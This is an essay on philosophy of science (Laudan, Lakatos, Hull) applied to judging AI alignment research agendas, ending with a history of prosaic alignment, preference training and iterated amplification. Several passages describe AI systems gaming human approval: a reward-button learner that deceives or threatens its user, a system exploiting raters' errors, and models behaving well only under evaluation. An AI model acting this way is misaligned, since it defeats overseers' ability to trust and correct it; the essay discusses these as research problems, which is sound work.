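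Gholson and Barker present this as a line of research whose core changed. But they also write that its leaders abandoned the conditioning programme for the rival cognitive programme, which sounds more like one unit replacing another. Both descriptions fit the events, and Laudan's 1977 definitions include no clear test for choosing between them.

### How a theory can change traditions

A theory can also outlive the tradition in which it began. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines within the caloric tradition, whose core was that heat is a fluid called caloric. NYU's lecture slides *After Kuhn* present his idea as an analogy with water, in which caloric does work when it "falls" from a hot place to a cold one, much as falling water turns a mill wheel. Physicists later absorbed Carnot's theory into the kinetic tradition, whose core is that heat is the motion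 of particles.

They had to amend the theory to do this. If heat is a fluid that only falls from hot to cold, as much of it leaves the engine as enters. On the kinetic view, some of the heat turns into work, so less leaves. But an engine still needs a hot place and a cold place, and still gets its work from the passage of heat between them. This part of the theory survived the change because it does not depend on what heat is made of.

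In Lakatos's terms, the theories before and after the change belong to different programmes because their cores differ. Laudan can describe the episode more simply, as one theory moving from a declining tradition to a better one. The problems that Carnot's theory solves then count towards the kinetic tradition. Similarly, researchers could develop an alignment technique under one agenda and then adopt it under another with different assumptions about AI systems. If the technique kept working, that would not show that the first agenda was still making progress.

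### Measuring progress by problems solved

Laudan divides problems into empirical and conceptual ones. An empirical problem is a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall regularly towards the earth. A theory solves an empirical problem if the theory and the initial conditions together entail at least an approximate description of the state of affairs to be explained. The theory does not have to be true. Laudan (1981) notes in *The Philosophy of Progress* that modern scientists consider Ptolemy's theory false but readily grant that it explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards.

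Laudan counts an unsolved empirical problem against a theory only if a rival has solved it, and he uses the word "anomaly" only for such problems. A theory with no competitors therefore has no anomalies, however many problems it leaves unsolved. A theory's standing can fall when a rival solves one of its unsolved problems, even if the theory itself hasn't changed.

Conceptual problems are faults in the theory itself. Internal problems include inconsistency and excessive vagueness. A theory has an external problem if it conflicts with another theory that people have good reason to accept, or if it merely seems implausible given that other theory.

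Gholson and Barker use Maxwell's theory of light to show why conceptual problems belong in the measure. Maxwell presented the theory in the early 1860s. It explained how light travels through crystals and, for the first time, why metals are opaque, but it gained few adherents before Heinrich Hertz detected radio waves in 1887. By Lakatos's measure, physicists should have preferred it to its stagnant rival long before then. Gholson and Barker attribute much of the delay to a conceptual problem, the conflict between Maxwell's new concept of force and the one in Newtonian mechanics.

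More contentiously, Laudan also counts it against a theory if it conflicts with philosophical, religious or political doctrines. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, infers from this that it would have been rational to mark down Galileo, Darwin and Mendel for contradicting well-entrenched ideologies. Laudan replies that such doctrines matter only to the extent that they are empirically well-founded, as he thinks each kind has been at some point in history. This would exclude mere dogma, but it requires the appraiser to judge the doctrine as well as the theory.

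Moser summarises how Laudan combines these elements into a theory's problem-solving effectiveness. As a formula, for a theory *T*:

$$E(T) = \sum_i s_i - \sum_j a_j - \sum_k c_k$$

Each *s* is the weight of an empirical problem that *T* has solved, each *a* is the weight of an anomaly for *T*, and each *c* is the weight of a conceptual problem for *T*.

Laudan gives guidelines for the weights. A solved problem is more important if it was an anomaly for other theories, if it concerns basic processes to which other processes reduce, or if it is more general than another problem, so that any solution to it also solves the narrower one. An anomaly weighs more when the gap between prediction and experiment is large and when it has long resisted solution. These guidelines don't produce numbers. Laudan conceded in 1981 that his approach still needed unambiguous criteria for distinguishing and weighting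 problems, and he described his model as a sketch. The formula is therefore most useful for making appraisers state which problems they count and how much weight they give each one.

For a tradition *R*, Laudan defines three further quantities:

- Momentary adequacy, *A(R, t)*, is the problem-solving effectiveness of the tradition's latest theories at time *t*.
- General progress is the difference between the adequacy of its newest theories and that of its oldest, or *A(R, now) − A(R, start)*.
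- Rate of progress is the change in momentary adequacy over a chosen span of time, or *[A(R, t₂) − A(R, t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)*.

A tradition is progressive over a period if its momentary adequacy rises. An old tradition may have made a great deal of general progress but now have a rate of progress close to zero, while a recent one may have a high rate but little general progress. An appraiser has to choose the period and decide how to combine the scores of rival theories within one tradition, such as the two kinds of aether theory.

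Effectiveness can rise even when empirical support falls, if the new theory removes a serious enough conceptual problem. Lakatos gives no credit for clearing up a confusion unless a new prediction follows. This difference matters for agent foundations, whose researchers mostly produce mathematics and clearer concepts and can point to few confirmed predictions.

### Acceptance and pursuit

Lakatos separated appraising a programme from advising people what to do about it, so he had little to offer a funder who must decide this year. Laudan proposes a rule for such decisions. It distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it without necessarily accepting it. He holds that people should accept the theories with the greatest problem-solving effectiveness, but that it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing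 faster than its rivals. *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), another set of lecture slides, notes that a scientist might therefore accept the ideas of a mainstream tradition while working on a marginal one that is advancing very quickly.

Laudan applies the distinction to the early Copernicans. He thinks it was rational for them to work on the idea that the earth moves round the sun, but not to accept it, because sixteenth-century evidence favoured its rivals. The historian Robert Westman objected that this rates the Copernicans' opponents, including the followers of Tycho Brahe, above the Copernicans. Laudan agrees that it probably does, and sees nothing wrong with that. What people can rationally accept depends on the evidence and arguments they have, and a theory's later success does not show that its first believers were justified. He takes the same view of Alfred Wegener's theory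 of continental drift in the 1930s.

This is a better answer to the funder than anything in Lakatos, because it explains how someone can sensibly pay for work while doubting its central assumptions. Supporting work despite such doubts is also common in alignment. Shimi, for example, would not bet on any current proposal but thinks the work is worth doing.

The rule has difficulties. A tradition that starts with almost nothing can reach a high rate by solving one or two problems, and a new one has no record to calculate a rate from. The result also depends on the chosen span, so the rule still faces a version of Feyerabend's question about how long to wait. For example, Prout's idea about atomic weights would probably have scored badly over most ten-year spans in the nineteenth century.

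NYU's *After Kuhn* raises the concern that if every scientist followed the fastest-moving tradition, nobody would be left to work on the others, and a field may do better to spread its effort across several traditions. Laudan's rule does not strictly forbid this, because it makes pursuing the fastest tradition rational without making every other choice irrational. A funder dividing a budget among several agendas could consider each one's rate of progress, but would need some further principle to decide how much to give the slower ones.

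### Ad hoc fixes and the charge of circularity

Moser argues that Laudan's measure gives scientists no reason to avoid ad hoc changes, which are made only to deal with a particular difficulty. If such a change increases problem-solving effectiveness, it is progressive by definition and therefore rational. Scientists could keep adding ad hoc hypotheses indefinitely, sacrificing the simplicity that modern science values.

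The weights partly answer this objection. A narrow patch solves a problem of little generality, so it earns little credit. If it also makes the theory vague or puts it in conflict with something well established, it creates a conceptual problem that may cancel the gain. But a narrow patch that is clear and consistent still counts as a small improvement. Bohr's followers replaced a term in a failing formula only because the new term fitted. Lakatos called this change degenerating, but Laudan's measure would give them some credit for it.

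So Moser is right about what the measure permits, but whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the appraisal. Someone who needs a formula to match known spectra may be content with the patch. Alignment researchers usually want confidence about situations they have not tested. Laudan would say that a change to a model that stops one known kind of bad behaviour has solved a problem, even if nobody had reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Lakatos's demand for successful new predictions is a better safeguard here.

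Moser also objects that the account is circular. Laudan defines rationality in terms of progress, and progress in terms of solved problems. But he holds that scientists need standards of rational adequacy to determine what counts as a solution, and that these standards change over time. Rationality and progress would then each depend on the other. Moser thinks that Laudan must give up either his distinctive idea of explaining rationality by progress or the standards for what counts as a solution.

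Laudan had given a possible answer a decade earlier, in reply to critics who complained that he did not separate good solutions from bad ones. He agreed that his account would be viciously circular if one had to know that a solution was good before counting it. On his account, one only has to check whether the theory entails a description of the problem, which is a question of logic. One then judges the theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves.

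This breaks the circle, but it makes Laudan choose between two incompatible accounts of a solution that Koertge had noticed in the 1977 book. In one, a solution is whatever meets the standards of the time, and in the other it is whatever stands in the right logical relation to the problem. To escape Moser's objection, Laudan has to rely on entailment and drop the changing standards, at least for counting solutions. Judgement then enters mainly through the weights, for which he admits he has no precise criteria.

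### Can anything outside a tradition judge it?

A tradition's methods are part of it and can change, so the tradition might come to be judged only by standards that suit it. Koertge illustrates this with two inmates of a madhouse who have both read Laudan. One feels that he is Napoleon and wants to know why. The other explains that Napoleon was the greatest person who ever lived, and that the first inmate is too. The second inmate then asks why the first has no white horse, and the first replies that people hate him for his greatness and torment him by keeping horses from him. These explanations entail the supposed facts and meet the standards of the madhouse, where an answer is good if it is pleasing. Koertge argues that the inmates are therefore making progress by Laudan's definitions.

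Laudan answered that rules of method do change, but people may not adopt whichever rules they like. At any time, some methods are better argued for than others, just as some explanations are better than others. Scientists should judge rival theories by the best methodology available, even though a better one may replace it later. The inmates are using a bad methodology. Laudan adds that a chapter of the 1977 book explains how to tell which methodology is best. As Koertge describes the test, the best model of rationality fits more of our shared intuitions about particular decisions in the history of science than its rivals do.

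By the time she published her comments, Koertge had conceded that some basic norms of science had changed. Galileo, for instance, had shown how experiments could support an idealised law that no real case exactly obeys, and Tycho and Kepler had begun to take experimental error into account. She still objected that Laudan says standards change without saying that they improve. She suggested that a better methodology should explain why the one before it worked as well as it did. Modern statistics, for example, shows that ignoring prior probabilities is a mistake, and why this does little harm when there is plenty of evidence.

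In *The Value of a Fixed Methodology* (1988), the philosopher John Worrall made a related objection to Laudan's later work. He argued that if no principle of appraisal stays fixed, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to hold now. Laudan replied in 1989 that scientists can revise their rules based on what they learn, as they revise theories, and still use the current rules to choose between theories.

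Drug trials illustrate the disagreement. Researchers began hiding from patients which treatment they were getting after learning that people often feel better simply because they expect to. On Laudan's view, the researchers adopted a new rule of method because they had discovered something about the world. On Worrall's view, they applied an old principle, that a test should rule out other plausible explanations, to a newly discovered explanation.

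Worrall's description seems better here because it explains why the new rule was an improvement. But a principle general enough to have stayed fixed for centuries will settle few disputes by itself. In Laudan's own account, the concern with solving empirical problems and avoiding conceptual ones also stays constant, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

Most alignment researchers would presumably accept that a test of a model's good behaviour should rule out that the model behaves well only because it is being evaluated. They disagree about whether experiments on current systems can rule this out for much more capable ones. Neither Worrall's fixed principle nor Laudan's appeal to the best available methodology can settle this disagreement, because researchers do not agree on which methodology is best.

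## When a tradition that changes is still the same tradition

Laudan allowed research traditions to change their deepest assumptions but gave no clear rule for when such a change ends a tradition. Without one, nobody can tell which successes and failures belong to the same tradition.

### The dilemma

The objection to Laudan has five steps:

1. Laudan claims, against Lakatos, that a tradition can change one of its deepest assumptions and remain the same tradition.
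2. Suppose that every such change in fact creates a new tradition. Then no tradition ever changes its deepest assumptions, and Laudan's unit has the same fixed core as Lakatos's.
3. Suppose instead that no such change creates a new tradition. Then any two lines of inquiry belong to one tradition if a series of changes leads from one to the other, however different they are.
4. So some deep changes must end a tradition, and others must not.
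5. Laudan therefore needs a rule for telling them apart, and the rule cannot be that the core stays the same.

The third step has absurd results. A long series of changes leads from medieval alchemy to modern chemistry, so an appraiser would have to weigh alchemy's failure to make gold against the success of the periodic table.

Laudan can accept the fourth step, so the dilemma does not refute him, but he then has to supply the rule. As Gholson and Barker summarise his position, a tradition needs some continuity, but any of its elements can change. This rules out both extremes but does not specify how much continuity is enough, or what kind.

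Moser notes a related tension in *Progress and Its Problems*. Laudan allows one tradition to have formulations that contradict each other (p. 79), but he also holds that scientists who break with a tradition's ontology have left the tradition (p. 80). Moser wonders whether a tradition has to be logically consistent at all.

Pages 79 and 80 are compatible if the first is about a tradition over its whole life and the second is about its members at one time. Martínez Velasco (1993), in *Presupuestos básicos de la ciencia y cambio científico*, explains the contradictory formulations in roughly this way, saying they arise because a tradition's theories keep evolving. He considers this flexibility a strength because it lets Laudan explain the continuity of science.

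But this reading makes it hard to see how an ontology ever changes. According to page 80, the first person to give up part of it leaves the tradition. If everyone else follows, either they have all left and started a new tradition, or the tradition has changed and the first person never left. In the second case, whether the innovator was still a member would depend on what other people did later.

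### An agenda that replaces everything

Suppose that an alignment agenda begins with five core commitments:

- Aim: make an AI system's answers trustworthy.
- World: advanced AI will be a single model.
- World: people can judge its answers without help.
- Method: train the system on people's judgements.
- Method: run tests on small models.

Its researchers then replace one commitment at each of five steps.

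| Version | New commitment | Shared with the version before | Shared with version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | (none) | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | Method: run tests on the largest models available | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | World: people need help from AI to judge answers | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | Method: monitor the system instead of training it on people's judgements | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | World: advanced AI will be many interacting agents | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
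| 5 | Aim: limit the harm done by systems that nobody can trust | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Each version keeps 80% of the one before, but version 5 keeps nothing of version 0.

If all five commitments belonged to a settled hard core, Lakatos would have to conclude that the programme ended at the first step, when researchers changed only the size of the models they tested. Each later step would also start a new programme, making six in total, and Version 5 would have to be judged on its own results alone.

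The number of traditions on Laudan's account depends on which page one follows. All six versions may be formulations of one tradition if we follow page 79. Page 80 implies three traditions, because the changes to the agenda's picture of the world at versions 2 and 4 each ended one. That page also describes a tradition as a set of both methodological and ontological rules, so a strict reader could count breaks with its methods too. This would give five traditions, only one fewer than Lakatos's six programmes.

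To choose between one, three and five, Laudan would have to know which commitments members could reject at each date without leaving the tradition. The percentages do not show this, so the rule must come from another source.

### Overlap between versions

The simplest rule is that two adjacent versions belong to the same tradition if they share most of their commitments. By this rule, all six versions of the invented agenda are one tradition. A stricter threshold still allows complete turnover unless it is 100%, which is Lakatos's rule. If an agenda replaces one of its *n* commitments at each step, adjacent versions share (*n* − 1)/*n* of them, but none of the original commitments remain after *n* steps. With 100 commitments, for example, adjacent versions share 99%.

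A funder could instead measure overlap with the founding version and require, say, 60%. Versions 1 and 2 would then belong to the same tradition as version 0, but version 3 would not. However, there is no special reason to measure from the founding version, and version 4 meets the threshold when measured from version 2. Version 2 would then belong to the same tradition as both version 0 and version 4, although versions 0 and 4 share only one commitment.

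A more demanding condition is that every pair must share some principle. The four astronomers from Copernicus to Newton meet it, even though no principle was common to them all. In the invented agenda, versions 0 to 4 meet it, but version 5 can't be added because it shares nothing with version 0. Versions 1 to 5 also meet the condition, so the rule produces two traditions that both contain versions 1 to 4.

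Rival programmes can also share principles. Newton's programme took over some elements of Descartes's, such as action by contact, but Gholson and Barker still count the two as competitors, one of which defeated the other. If sharing some principle were enough to put two programmes in the same tradition, Descartes's would belong to Newton's tradition.

An overlap test can also exclude too much. A single discovery may undermine three linked commitments. A group that drops all three in one year fails a test requiring 80% overlap from one year to the next, while a group that drops them one at a time over three years passes, even though both groups had the same reasons and ended with the same commitments. The percentages also depend on how one divides up the commitments. Training on people's judgements could count as one commitment or two: that training can fix a system's behaviour, and that people's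 judgements are the right thing to train on.

### The same problems

A tradition needs more than shared problems to remain the same tradition, as an example from the psychology of learning shows. In the early 1930s, I. Krechevsky studied rats that made systematic choices before they had learned a task, such as preferring one position. He argued that the rats were testing hypotheses. In 1936, Kenneth Spence answered with a mathematical account in which conditioning produced these patterns and determined which would occur and when. The two men worked on the same problem, but Gholson and Barker assign them to rival programmes with opposed cores.

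Laudan could not have used shared problems as his rule for when a tradition is still the same, because he needed them to explain how people can compare competing traditions. According to Martínez Velasco, Laudan held that competing traditions have more problems in common than problems of their own.

The rule also excludes traditions that narrow their scope. *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* notes that Laudan saw nothing unusual or bad in a later theory covering less territory than an earlier one, since a retreat is sometimes necessary. An alignment agenda that gives up on one kind of AI system to concentrate on another may be making such a retreat.

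A better version of the rule is based on why people made the change. If members revised a commitment to solve a difficulty they already recognised, the revision seems to belong to the tradition's own development. But this version can also count a move to a different tradition as development of the old one. Gholson and Barker use Frank Restle's move from conditioning to hypothesis-testing as an example. Restle later explained in a letter that the equations of his conditioning theory were almost impossible to solve, and that by about 1957 he was "thoroughly tired of so gluey a theory". After he presented an even more complicated version and William Estes joked about its complexity, he looked for something simpler and arrived at a model like Krechevsky's.

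His change responded to a problem within conditioning theory, but it led him to adopt the core of a rival programme. The reason for a change is good evidence that the change was not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the tradition survived.

### The same people

In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher of biology David Hull treated conceptual systems as lineages, much as he treated species. On his view, an organism belongs to a species because of its ancestry, and the members of a species need not all have any feature in common. Ideas similarly belong to one lineage because researchers passed them on to one another, for instance by teaching, working together and building on published work. Their content may change a great deal along the way, since belonging to the lineage does not depend on how similar the beliefs are.

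If one group wrote all six versions of the invented agenda and based each on the one before, the versions form a single lineage. A historian can establish this without first deciding which commitments were essential. Lineages can split, so Hull's approach can readily describe an agenda whose members go in different directions.

But people and citations cross the boundaries an appraiser cares about. Restle and Estes were leading conditioning theorists who moved to the cognitive programme. Spence discussed Krechevsky's work to explain it away, so a citation map would link the two unless it separated papers that relied on earlier work from papers that attacked it.

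Tracing a tradition through its people also gives the wrong result when the tradition revives after a long gap. Psychologists heard little about the cognitive programme for more than two decades. Its revival around 1960 drew on two movements, one in the mainstream of the conditioning programme and the other on its edge. Tracing people would therefore place the revived programme in the conditioning lineage and leave out Krechevsky, whose core it shared.

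Hull could reply that the history really was this tangled, and that lineages record descent rather than resemblance. That is a fair defence of using lineages in writing history. But an appraiser wants to know whether evidence for an earlier version supports the present one, and descent alone does not settle this. A team whose method failed may later do excellent work on something else, but that work does not show that the method works.

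### A more abstract core

A Lakatosian can deny that the core of the invented agenda ever changed. All six versions aim to make advanced AI less dangerous, so one could treat that aim as the hard core and move everything else into the protective belt. The agenda would then be one programme with a fixed core.

A core this broad would put nearly every other alignment agenda in the same programme. It also serves none of the purposes Lakatos gave a hard core, since researchers can't use it to decide what to predict or where to look for a fault. Gholson and Barker object to cores of this kind. They argue that in Lakatos's account a core commitment is part of a theory that scientists use to make predictions, so whoever used it must have stated it explicitly. They conclude that the core changed between Copernicus and Newton, unless we deny that we know how these men made their predictions.

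Their requirement may be too strict for a young field. An agenda's founders may never write down an assumption because none of them doubts it. Laudan allowed that some of a tradition's guiding principles may become clear only after long philosophical analysis.

A reasonable compromise is to accept an abstract statement of the core only if evidence from before the change shows that people relied on it, for example by rejecting work that conflicted with it or by blaming something else when results went against it. By this standard, Prout's supporters could not claim that they had always meant physically separable elements, because before 1910 they had judged purity by chemical methods.

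### Aims, methods and theories that change separately

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan took up the related question of how a deep change can be rational. Kuhn's critics read him as holding that scientists' theories of what exists, their methods and their aims all change together in a revolution, which would leave nothing fixed by which to judge the change. Laudan answered that the three can change separately.

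Martinez (2018), in *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change*, sets out the model as a sequence, where *O* is the ontology, *M* the methods and *V* the values or aims:

$$(O_1, M_1, V_1) \rightarrow (O_2, M_1, V_1) \rightarrow (O_2, M_2, V_2)$$

In the first step, scientists adopt a new ontology but keep their old methods and aims, which they can use to decide whether the new ontology is better. In the second, they revise their methods and aims while keeping the new ontology. Someone who compares only the beginning with the end sees a revolution, because every part is different. Laudan thought people often mistake a gradual process for a sudden one in this way.

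His example of a change in aims is that scientists once sought infallible knowledge but by the late nineteenth century had come to accept knowledge that is only highly probable. On his account, their ontology and methods did not change at the same time.

Martinez raises two objections to Laudan. The first is that a record of gradual change cannot guarantee that aims, methods and ontology will never all change at once. This is true, but Laudan does not need a guarantee, because deep changes need not be irrational if they can happen in stages, and he can judge each case by what happened. The second objection is that Laudan recognises too few changes of aim. Martinez thinks that, after Einstein, scientists also stopped accepting explanations in terms of innate properties. If several aims have changed, some may have changed together with methods and ontology. Such a case would be more damaging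 to Laudan, but Martinez only calls for more historical work and does not establish one.

The model suits alignment agendas well because its three parts correspond closely to commitments about aim, world and method. In the invented agenda, researchers always have four unchanged commitments against which to judge the fifth. They can reject a method because it does not serve their aim, or give up an aim because what they have learned about AI systems makes it look unattainable.

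Laudan's 1984 account explains how people can reasonably cross a boundary between units, but it does not fix where the boundary lies. In the scheme as Martinez presents it, the sequence begins with "Paradigm 1" and ends with "Paradigm 2", so gradual change is a way of getting from one paradigm to another.

### Testing the claims against history

Laudan also wanted historians to check such claims. In 1986, Laudan and colleagues restated the views of Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and others in one vocabulary, using "guiding assumptions" as a common name for paradigms, programmes and traditions. This let them set incompatible theses side by side:

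- Central elements never change until scientists abandon the whole set (Lakatos and Kuhn).
- Central elements sometimes change piecemeal (Laudan).
- In a revolution, guiding assumptions change abruptly and totally (Kuhn).
- In a revolution, they do not change abruptly and totally (Laudan and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin).

*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan 1988) collects 16 case studies designed to test theses of this kind. The early chapters cover Galileo's Copernicanism, Newton's rejection of a mechanical aether, and the vortex theory of motion between 1687 and 1713. Other chapters cover chemistry up to the twentieth century.

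If a historian finds that scientists gave up their guiding assumptions one by one, over decades, she has a direct counterexample to the claim that such assumptions change abruptly and totally. It is much harder to use historical cases to decide between Lakatos and Laudan. Suppose she finds a group that dropped a central assumption and kept the rest. She can report that the set of assumptions changed piecemeal, which supports Laudan, or that the group abandoned one set and adopted a similar one, which is consistent with Lakatos. She has to decide whether it was the same set before she can record the result, so the test presupposes the rule Laudan needs for telling when a changed set is still the same one.

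Designing such tests presents further difficulties. The course handout *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science* raises the questions of how to define the success of a set of guiding assumptions and whether empirical success can be separated from conceptual, social or theological success. Historians who defined success differently could reach different verdicts on the same episode.

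In 1985, Gholson and Barker made a smaller comparison of physics and the psychology of learning. They argued mainly against the popular picture, drawn from Kuhn, in which one paradigm at a time dominates a science. In physics, they count three large programmes competing in the seventeenth century and at least five around the time of Einstein's revolution. In psychology, they follow the conditioning and cognitive programmes from about 1930 to 1970. In both fields, rivals coexisted for decades, borrowed from each other and sometimes recovered after stagnating. The relativity programme stagnated in the 1940s and 1950s until radio astronomers discovered objects such as pulsars and quasars. The cognitive programme was similarly dormant before 1960.

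All this fits Lakatos, but Gholson and Barker think that his fixed core fails in both physics and psychology. Their evidence from physics is that no common principle lasted from Copernicus to Newton, a span of almost 150 years. For psychology, they cite changes of view that researchers published while still active.

Their most useful psychological example is mediation theory, which began with an experiment by Margaret Kuenne in 1946. In such experiments, a subject learns to choose the larger of two shapes and then faces a new pair. Children of all ages again chose the larger shape when the new pair was close in size to the old one, but only those older than about six or seven did so when it was much bigger. Kuenne suggested that language had changed how the older children learned, but still explained both groups' behaviour by conditioning. By 1962, Howard and Tracy Kendler had proposed that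 older children silently name what they see, which adds a second conditioned link between the sight and the response. Later mediation theorists gave up the assumption that all learning is conditioning, and held that younger children learn mostly by conditioning while older children and adults test hypotheses.

This is a clearer case of core change than Restle's. While working on the problem Kuenne had posed, the theorists restricted the old commitment to some of the cases it had covered instead of discarding it. But this is limited evidence for Laudan, because Gholson and Barker chose their episodes to illustrate the models, and Laudan commented on a draft.

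### The five identity questions

None of the four rules works alone, but each points to evidence worth collecting. One can turn that evidence into five questions about any two dated versions of an agenda:

1. **What were the dated commitments of aim, world and method?** The answer should rest on what people wrote or did at the time, so that nobody can rewrite the core afterwards. It should also show whether they had defended a commitment against contrary results, because otherwise the agenda may not yet have had a settled core.
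2. **Which commitments survived each step?** If all of them did, only the protective belt changed. It matters more which commitments the rest of the work depended on than how many there were.
3. **Did the change answer a problem that the earlier version recognised?** An earlier paper that lists the difficulty as unsolved is good evidence. A new explanation of why the old aim never mattered is not.
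4. **Do researchers still use the earlier results?** Using a result means relying on it in later work. A citation in the introduction, or a citation by a critic, is not enough.
5. **Does anyone still hold the old core?** If so, one needs to know whether they are still producing work, and whether they regard the newer version as a continuation of their own.

A tradition whose core has changed is probably still the same tradition if some important commitments survived, the revision dealt with a recognised problem, researchers still rely on the earlier results, and few people continue with the old core. The later version can then be judged on the earlier version's record too, including its failures.

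An agenda has probably been replaced if the commitments that held its earlier work together are gone and the new ones came from a rival or answer a different problem. Some of the earlier results may still be in use, just as physicists kept using Carnot's results after they gave up the caloric theory, so continued use is not enough to show that the agenda survived. The new agenda should get credit for what it does with those results, but not for the old agenda's whole record.

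If two or more groups build on the same earlier work but hold incompatible cores, the tradition has probably branched. One of the groups may still hold the old core. The branches share a record up to the split, but a later success in one does not count for the others. The fifth question is especially important here, because an appraiser who looks only at the best-known group may mistake a split for a core change.

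The questions help with the unsettled case of Restle and Estes, who gave up core assumptions of conditioning theory. The conditioning programme is best described as having branched, with one branch joining the rival cognitive programme. Conditioning research continued without Restle and Estes, although Gholson and Barker describe it as stagnant by the 1980s, and the core that Restle and Estes adopted already belonged to the cognitive programme. The case does resemble core change in that they were responding to problems that conditioning theorists recognised, and cognitive psychologists went on using some of their mathematics, including Markov models, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

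For the invented agenda, the answer depends on which versions one compares. The step from version 0 to version 1 is a core change if researchers made it to solve a recognised problem and still use the earlier results. Version 5 is a replacement for version 0, because none of the original commitments survived. These verdicts would contradict each other if "the same agenda" meant strict identity, because if each version were identical to the next, the first would be identical to the last. But appraisal only requires two versions to be close enough to share a record. That can be true of every consecutive pair and false of the first and last versions, so anyone who claims that an agenda has stayed the same should specify which two dates they are comparing.

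## Prosaic alignment since 2016

Prosaic alignment has a clear starting date, which makes it a convenient first case for the five identity questions. In November 2016 Christiano argued that aligning "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without new insight into intelligence, should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. The name was still in use five years later, when Evan Hubinger defended the agenda's prospects in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). The methods had changed by then and have changed further since.

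### What Christiano asked for

Christiano's aim was less demanding than MIRI's. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. For MIRI, success would require a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano also thought alignment was reasonably likely to be easy, partly because many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible.

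He put the chance that developers would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and he expected them to train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Nobody knew how to make such a system carry out human wishes instead of maximising some easily calculated signal. He also thought building the system would teach developers little about aligning it, so researchers had no reason to wait.

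An obvious objection was that nobody yet knew the details of the future design. Christiano answered by bounding how much that knowledge would help. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the likeliest design has probability *p*. Researchers who work only on that design have a probability *p* of working on the right one, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most 1/*p* times as valuable. If *p* is 25%, waiting to learn the design would make their work at most four times as valuable, and they would lose the years they spent waiting.

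Christiano's method was to study existing learning techniques and look for scalable ways to align them. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay he wrote in the same period, explains that a scalable technique keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. A technique that made a system 1% harder to deploy would be acceptable, but one that needed continuous innovation to keep pace with AI, or that relied on people making unknown discoveries later, would not.

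Alignment techniques also had to keep AI systems competitive. If developers can keep control of their systems only by making them less effective, anyone who skimps on safety gains an advantage. Christiano worried that a few such developers could rapidly overtake an honest majority.

Two of his examples show how he applied the standard. In the first, a user rewards a reinforcement learner by pressing a button. If the learner is better than the user at planning parties, it will produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not they are good, and it may deceive or threaten the user to get more reward. This technique becomes more dangerous as systems improve. In the second, a car learns to drive by copying a human driver. It will never drive much better than a human, and will even copy the fraction of a second people take to react to brake lights, so this technique falls behind as systems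 improve.

It is harder to say how firmly Christiano held this standard. He called it a strategy for finding research problems, not a prediction. He guessed that by the time people could build AI systems that do anything much, they would be good at making those systems do what people want, in which case nobody would need a special technique. He also discussed other ways of organising research, such as building toy problems that are already difficult, and called some of them reasonable.

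The standard was not unique to prosaic alignment. Christiano credited MIRI with a very similar one, and Taylor (2016), which set out a machine-learning agenda for MIRI, required solutions to apply to systems much more capable than existing ones. A solution would be unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on a system being unable to think of a particular strategy. Prosaic alignment differed in 2016 because its proponents believed they could meet this standard without a deeper theory of intelligence.

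*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) approached current systems from a more practical direction. It listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Christiano co-wrote it with, among others, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and John Schulman, who went on to work on the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The agenda therefore had at least two sources, and only one started from the question of what would still work on a far more capable system.

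### Training on human preferences

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the agenda's best-known method, preference training, in 2017. It has five steps:

1. The system produces two outputs for the same task.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.
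5. People compare some of the new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model gives each output a score *r*, and treats the probability that a person prefers output *a* to output *b* as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made.

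The first systems learned simple behaviours in toy environments. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. The company's raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The effect is large, but the researcher Beth Barnes has noted that it probably reflects some overfitting, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model on raters' judgements.

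Preference training is more practical than the reward button, since people only have to judge a sample of the outputs. But the reward still comes from human approval, so the method has the party planner's weakness. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, states this weakness more formally. Let *R* be the approval of fallible judges and *R\** the correct verdict, which nobody can observe. A system that can predict *R* − *R\**, the judges' errors, can increase its reward by giving wrong answers that the judges will approve.

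Preference training therefore did not meet Christiano's own standard for scalability. He and his colleagues justified it as a first step towards a method that would.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's main proposal for such a method was iterated amplification, which alignment researchers discussed widely from about 2018. It works like this:

1. Train a model to answer questions as a person would.
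2. Give a person a harder question and several copies of the model. The person splits the question into parts, gives each part to a copy and combines the answers.
3. Train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together.
4. Replace the old copies with copies of the new model, and repeat from step 2.

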